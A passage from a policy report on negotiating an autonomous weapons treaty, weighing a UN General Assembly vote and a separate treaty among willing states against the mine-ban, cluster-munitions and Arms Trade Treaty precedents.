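The Assembly has so far used its majority mainly to send the question back to the CCW. It also held consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to the more than sixty UN members outside the convention. According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, the Dutch representative there called the expert group's mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The consultations gave more countries a chance to speak, particularly those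 without the staff to follow the Geneva talks, but participants did not draft rules.

The UN General Assembly could also adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power that abstains may still join later. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

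The arms trade treaty is a useful precedent for autonomous weapons because it combined negotiation by consensus with adoption by vote. The major powers helped to write the text, and a few objectors could not then block it. But delegates in 2013 had a complete treaty to vote on, while the CCW has only a set of elements. If the talks produce a full draft by 2028 and one or two states block it, its supporters could take it to New York for a vote. That option would give them less reason to accept every late deletion.

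The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations itself. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Defenders of the CCW fear that a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would also fail to include the states that have them.

### Treaties among willing states

Governments have twice left the CCW to write a ban elsewhere. In May 1996 the parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to write one, and eleven months later they adopted a treaty in Oslo banning anti-personnel mines. They had agreed that they could vote if necessary, so they were able to refuse when the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The United States stayed out of the treaty.

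Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in early 2007, after a CCW Review Conference had failed to agree on negotiations. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither ban.

Both treaties still seem to have affected states that stayed out. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997 and hardly used them for more than two decades afterwards. Open international trade in these mines almost ended. Singapore has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the Singaporean company ST Engineering stopped making cluster munitions in 2015. Textron, the last American manufacturer, followed in 2016. In the fifteen years after the treaty, the only known American use of cluster munitions was a strike in Yemen in 2009.

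Public campaigns and the poor reputation of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were already changing policy before the treaties. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the ban, and last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003. The treaties probably strengthened that trend by taking away customers and making the weapons embarrassing to sell.

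The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did much less to restrain states that thought they needed these weapons in a major war. Russia has used both on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Some members of the mine ban treaty have even left it because they fear Russia.

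A treaty on autonomous weapons might have even less influence on outsiders. Customers and investors could easily tell that Textron was making cluster munitions, but a drone's autonomy may be only a software setting. A company could sell one army a version that waits for a pilot's approval and another army a version that doesn't. Armies also expect much more from autonomous drones than they did from cluster munitions. But a company that wanted to sell to many treaty members would have a reason to build the restricted version well, and other buyers might then choose it too.

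The effect would depend on who joined. France, Germany and Italy, which make advanced weapons, supported the call for a strict negotiating mandate but wanted to negotiate in the CCW. France had said in September that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. South Africa opposed moving the talks. The United Kingdom, which belongs to both earlier treaties, did not sign the October call. So the nearly 100 countries that wanted a binding instrument in November might not all follow Austria or Brazil into a separate process.

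Campaigners wanted to leave the CCW talks at once. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) also includes the words "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold reached the same conclusion. But campaigners need governments to host and negotiate a treaty, and the November compromise gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Canada and Norway found partners quickly because the CCW had plainly failed to agree on what those partners wanted. This time CCW members have agreed to keep working on something that could still become a treaty. That agreement may delay a separate treaty for longer than a collapse of the talks would have.
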